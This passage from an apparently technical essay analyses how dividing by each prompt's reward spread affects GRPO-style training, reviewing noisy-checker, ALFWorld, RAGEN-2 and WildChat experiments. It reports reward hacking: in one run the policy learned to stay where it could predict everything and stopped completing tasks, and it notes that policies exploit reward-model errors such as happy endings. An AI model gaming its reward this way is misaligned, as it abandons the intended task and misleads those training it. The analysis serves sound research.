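Hou reaches a more favourable conclusion about division and noise. Suppose an automatic checker reports the wrong verdict with probability $\epsilon$. If the true reward is $\eta$, either 0 or 1, the average reported reward is

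$$(1-2\epsilon)\,\eta+\epsilon$$

When 10% of verdicts are flipped, the average reward gap between right and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to 0.8, and all rewards shift by 0.1. Hou argues that subtracting the group's average reward removes the shift and dividing by the spread exactly removes the shrinkage, so only some extra randomness remains.

The shift cancels, but the shrinkage doesn't, because the flipped verdicts add variance of their own and so the measured spread doesn't shrink by the same factor. On a question with a 5% success rate, the true spread is 0.22, and flipping 10% of the verdicts widens the measured spread to 0.35. The average divided gradient then falls to half its noise-free value on that question, compared with 80% on a question with a 50% success rate.

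Dividing by the spread also magnifies flipped rewards on questions where they are the only source of differences. If all eight responses are wrong, the checker has a 57% chance of accepting at least one. A single accepted response gets an advantage of 0.88 without division and 2.65 with it, although it is no better than the rest.

Hou's model still learned well with such errors. With 10% of verdicts flipped, two runs achieved 91% and 106% of the accuracy gain from training with a perfect checker. With 30% flipped, two runs achieved 61% and 83%, measured earlier in training and on a different set of problems. Adam can compensate for the part of the shrinkage that all questions share, and random errors average out over many updates. Every run with flipped verdicts used own-spread division, so the experiment doesn't show whether division made training more or less robust.

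A learned reward model's fixed errors, by contrast, don't average out.

### A tiny reward magnified by division

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows how badly training can go when division magnifies a reward that the policy can exploit. Wang trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of a household. The model earned 10 points for completing a task and 0 for failing. It also had to predict some features of what it would observe next, such as its location, and it earned 0.1 times the improvement in accuracy since its previous prediction. These prediction rewards could total at most 0.1 per attempt, a hundredth of the reward for success.

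The model made four attempts at each task. When all four failed, their task rewards were equal, so their total rewards differed almost entirely because of the prediction rewards and a small penalty for invalid actions. Dividing by their own spread then scaled those differences up to the usual size.

Reducing the prediction reward didn't help, because dividing by the spread cancels any coefficient that multiplies all the differences in a group. When Wang reduced the coefficient from 0.1 to 0.01, the largest advantages in failed groups stayed at about 7, compared with around 0.1 without division.

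| Extra reward | Treatment of spread | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | own-spread division | 49.5% |
| Prediction | own-spread division | 1.0% |
| Prediction | no division | 51.6% |
| None | no division | 52.6% |
| Prediction | own-spread division, failed groups left out | 39.6% |
| Random, with the same variance | own-spread division | 23.4% |

The success rates are averages over the last six checks during training, and most come from single runs. In the collapsed run, the policy learned to stay in situations where it could predict everything perfectly and stopped completing tasks. Models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters collapsed too.

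Removing the division restored normal performance, but the prediction reward brought no benefit, since the undivided run without it did just as well. The differences between 49.5%, 51.6% and 52.6% are within the noise of the checks. But on a larger test of 140 games, the undivided run without prediction rewards scored 57.9%, while the run with own-spread division and the same seed scored 42.9%. So division may have done some harm even without prediction rewards, perhaps by magnifying the penalty for invalid actions.

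None of the runs in Wang's table used shared-spread division. But the run that left out failed groups still divided every other group's rewards by that group's own spread, and it didn't collapse. This suggests that the collapse came from the weight own-spread division gives to failed groups, not from a general change in step size.

The random reward had the same variance as the prediction reward, but the policy couldn't influence it. It cut the success rate by about half without causing a collapse. The prediction reward was worse because the policy could learn to earn it. A reward model's fixed errors are more like the prediction reward, since a policy can learn to exploit them by writing happy endings or adding headings. When the responses to a prompt are about equally good, dividing by the spread may magnify only these errors.

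The result also shows that the curvature argument is incomplete. A prompt with nearly equal rewards has low curvature, so a long step on it won't overshoot. But whether the step is worth taking depends on what the small differences in reward measure. In Wang's failed groups, those differences measured how predictable the model had made its surroundings.

The ALFWorld experiments still differ greatly from ordinary RLHF. The rewards came from fixed rules, the prediction reward was artificial, and the implementation computed the spread over the rewards from every step of all four attempts, up to 200 numbers. If it had pooled only four numbers, no advantage could have exceeded 1.5. An ordinary group of eight responses allows advantages of up to 2.65, so it would magnify small differences less than the larger pool did. The experiments also measured only the share of tasks completed, counting every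 task equally.

### Training only on prompts with a wide spread

If prompts with little spread contribute mostly noise, developers could leave them out. Wang and colleagues tested this in *RAGEN-2* on games, puzzles and other tasks. Before each update, they ranked the prompts in the batch by reward variance and kept the highest-ranked ones until these made up a set share of the total variance, such as 90%. They also scaled the loss to keep the step size comparable, so the test isolates the choice of prompts fairly well.

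On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, selection kept about three of eight prompts per batch and raised the success rate from 12.9% to 23.6%. Another experiment ranked the prompts by variance and used one quarter of them in each of four runs.

| Prompts used for training | Success rate on Sokoban |
|---|---|
| Quarter with the highest variance | 21.1% |
| Second quarter | 19.5% |
| Third quarter | 10.7% |
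| Quarter with the lowest variance | 11.0% |

Wang and colleagues describe the decline as steady, though the last quarter did slightly better than the third. The big drop comes between the second and third quarters, where the variance falls from at least 1.5 to at most 0.2. Prompts with substantial variance therefore did clearly better than those with almost none, but there is little evidence that more variance is always better. Training on the top quarter alone also beat training on all the prompts.

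We can also use the selection experiments to compare GRPO with Dr. GRPO. The table shows the peak success rate without selection and how much selection changed it.

| Task | GRPO | With selection | Dr. GRPO | With selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 12.1% | +9.0 | 12.1% | −0.4 |
| FrozenLake | 70.9% | −3.0 | 23.2% | +0.6 |
| MetaMathQA | 91.2% | +1.2 | 91.2% | +1.4 |
| Countdown | 95.7% | +2.2 | 96.5% | +1.4 |

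If the noise argument is right, selection should help GRPO more, because only own-spread division gives full-sized advantages to the prompts that selection leaves out. The average gain was larger for GRPO, at 2.4 points compared with 0.8. (Wang and colleagues give GRPO's average gain as 3.7, which doesn't match the four changes they list.) But the whole difference comes from Sokoban, so this is weak support for the argument.

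On FrozenLake, by contrast, GRPO without selection succeeded in 70.9% of games, and Dr. GRPO without selection in 23.2%. If the division caused this gap, its benefit was far larger than any difference on GSM8K. But Dr. GRPO also treats response length differently. The experiment also had no run that divided all prompts' advantages by one shared spread, so the gap might instead have arisen because Dr. GRPO's smaller advantages left the reward too weak compared with the KL penalty and the bonus for varied output. On the other three tasks, the two methods were nearly equal.

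Selection can also hurt. It lowered GRPO's score on FrozenLake by 3 points in one set-up and 5 in another. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how much reward variance differs between prompts. Its standard deviation across prompts was 1.2–1.3 times its mean in two Sokoban set-ups but only 0.33 times in the second FrozenLake set-up. When all prompts have similar variance, selecting by rank mostly discards useful data at random. This explanation is plausible but not well tested, because the comparison covers only three set-ups.

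Another drawback of selecting prompts by variance, which average success rates don't show, is that it leaves out both the prompts the model has solved and those it is stuck on. It would usually leave out the tablet question, despite its high stakes.

### A comparison with a learned reward model

Li and colleagues compared training with and without dividing by each prompt's own reward spread. Their rewards came from Athene-RM-8B, a reward model trained on human comparisons, so their test is most relevant to RLHF. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, with eight responses per prompt.

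The researchers wanted the policy's answers to be varied as well as good, so they tested the division with three rewards. The first was the reward model's score alone. The second multiplied the score by the share of a response's four-word sequences that appeared in none of the other responses. The third multiplied the score by a measure of how many of the other responses differed in meaning, according to a trained classifier.

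GPT-4o judged the answers on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. AlpacaEval measures how often the judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's, here corrected for length. Arena-Hard is similar but corrected for style, and Li and colleagues used its creative-writing prompts. A third benchmark, NoveltyBench, measures how many answers to the same prompt differ in meaning.

| Reward | Division | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard, creative writing | Different answers |
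|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | own spread | 48.74 | 61.1 | 2.08 |
| Score alone | none | 52.57 | 68.1 | 2.28 |
| Score × unusual word sequences | own spread | 48.48 | 65.3 | 2.79 |
| Score × unusual word sequences | none | 53.82 | 71.9 | 3.59 |
| Score × difference in meaning | own spread | 51.64 | 69.7 | 3.35 |
| Score × difference in meaning | none | 55.15 | 68.8 | 5.49 |

Removing the division improved every result except one. With the reward for differences in meaning, the creative-writing score fell from 69.7 to 68.8, well within the margin of error of about 3 to 4 points. The 7-point gain for the score alone is larger, but the two error ranges still overlap slightly. Li and colleagues trained one model per method, so these ranges cover only the uncertainty in the evaluation and not any variation between training runs.

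Of the three comparisons, the one that uses the score alone is the most informative about reward spread, and like the others it favours removing the division. The other two multiply the score by a measure of diversity, so their spread depends partly on an arbitrary constant in the scores. Subtracting a prompt's average normally removes this constant, but it can't do so after the multiplication. If all the scores on a prompt lie near 10, small differences in diversity produce large differences in the combined reward. If they lie near zero, the same differences have little effect, and if they are negative, the more unusual response gets the lower reward.

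It's less certain that the gain came from changing how much each prompt counts, because Li and colleagues had no run that divided every prompt's advantages by the same spread. If Athene's scores typically have a spread of 2 on a prompt, removing the division doubles the average advantage and the weight of the reward relative to a KL penalty. If the typical spread is 0.5, removing it halves both. Either change could have improved the win rates even if every prompt had kept the same relative weight.

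The explanation based on noise is also untested. Li and colleagues didn't measure how noisy Athene's scores are on different prompts or compare the effect of division on prompts with more and less noise. Division may have hurt because it magnified tiny differences between equally good answers. It may equally have hurt because the prompts with larger gaps in Athene's scores are also the ones where answers differ more clearly by GPT-4o's judgments. In that case the reward spread would carry useful information about quality, but possibly only about the kinds of quality that affect both automatic judges' ratings.

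An average improvement could also hide losses on some kinds of prompt. On Arena-Hard's second set, called "hard prompts", standard GRPO scored 33.9, while the undivided runs with the two diversity rewards scored 31.3 and 31.1. The difference is close to the margin of error, and it may be due to the diversity rewards, since Li and colleagues report no undivided run with the score alone on this set. Still, the runs that did better on creative writing did no better here, and possibly worse.

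AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard count a win the same whether the losing answer misspelled "flour" or left out a dangerous symptom, and a judge that overlooks the missing symptom may pick the wrong winner. Removing the division could therefore raise the win rate while making medical answers worse, if medical prompts were few enough or the judge missed the mistakes.
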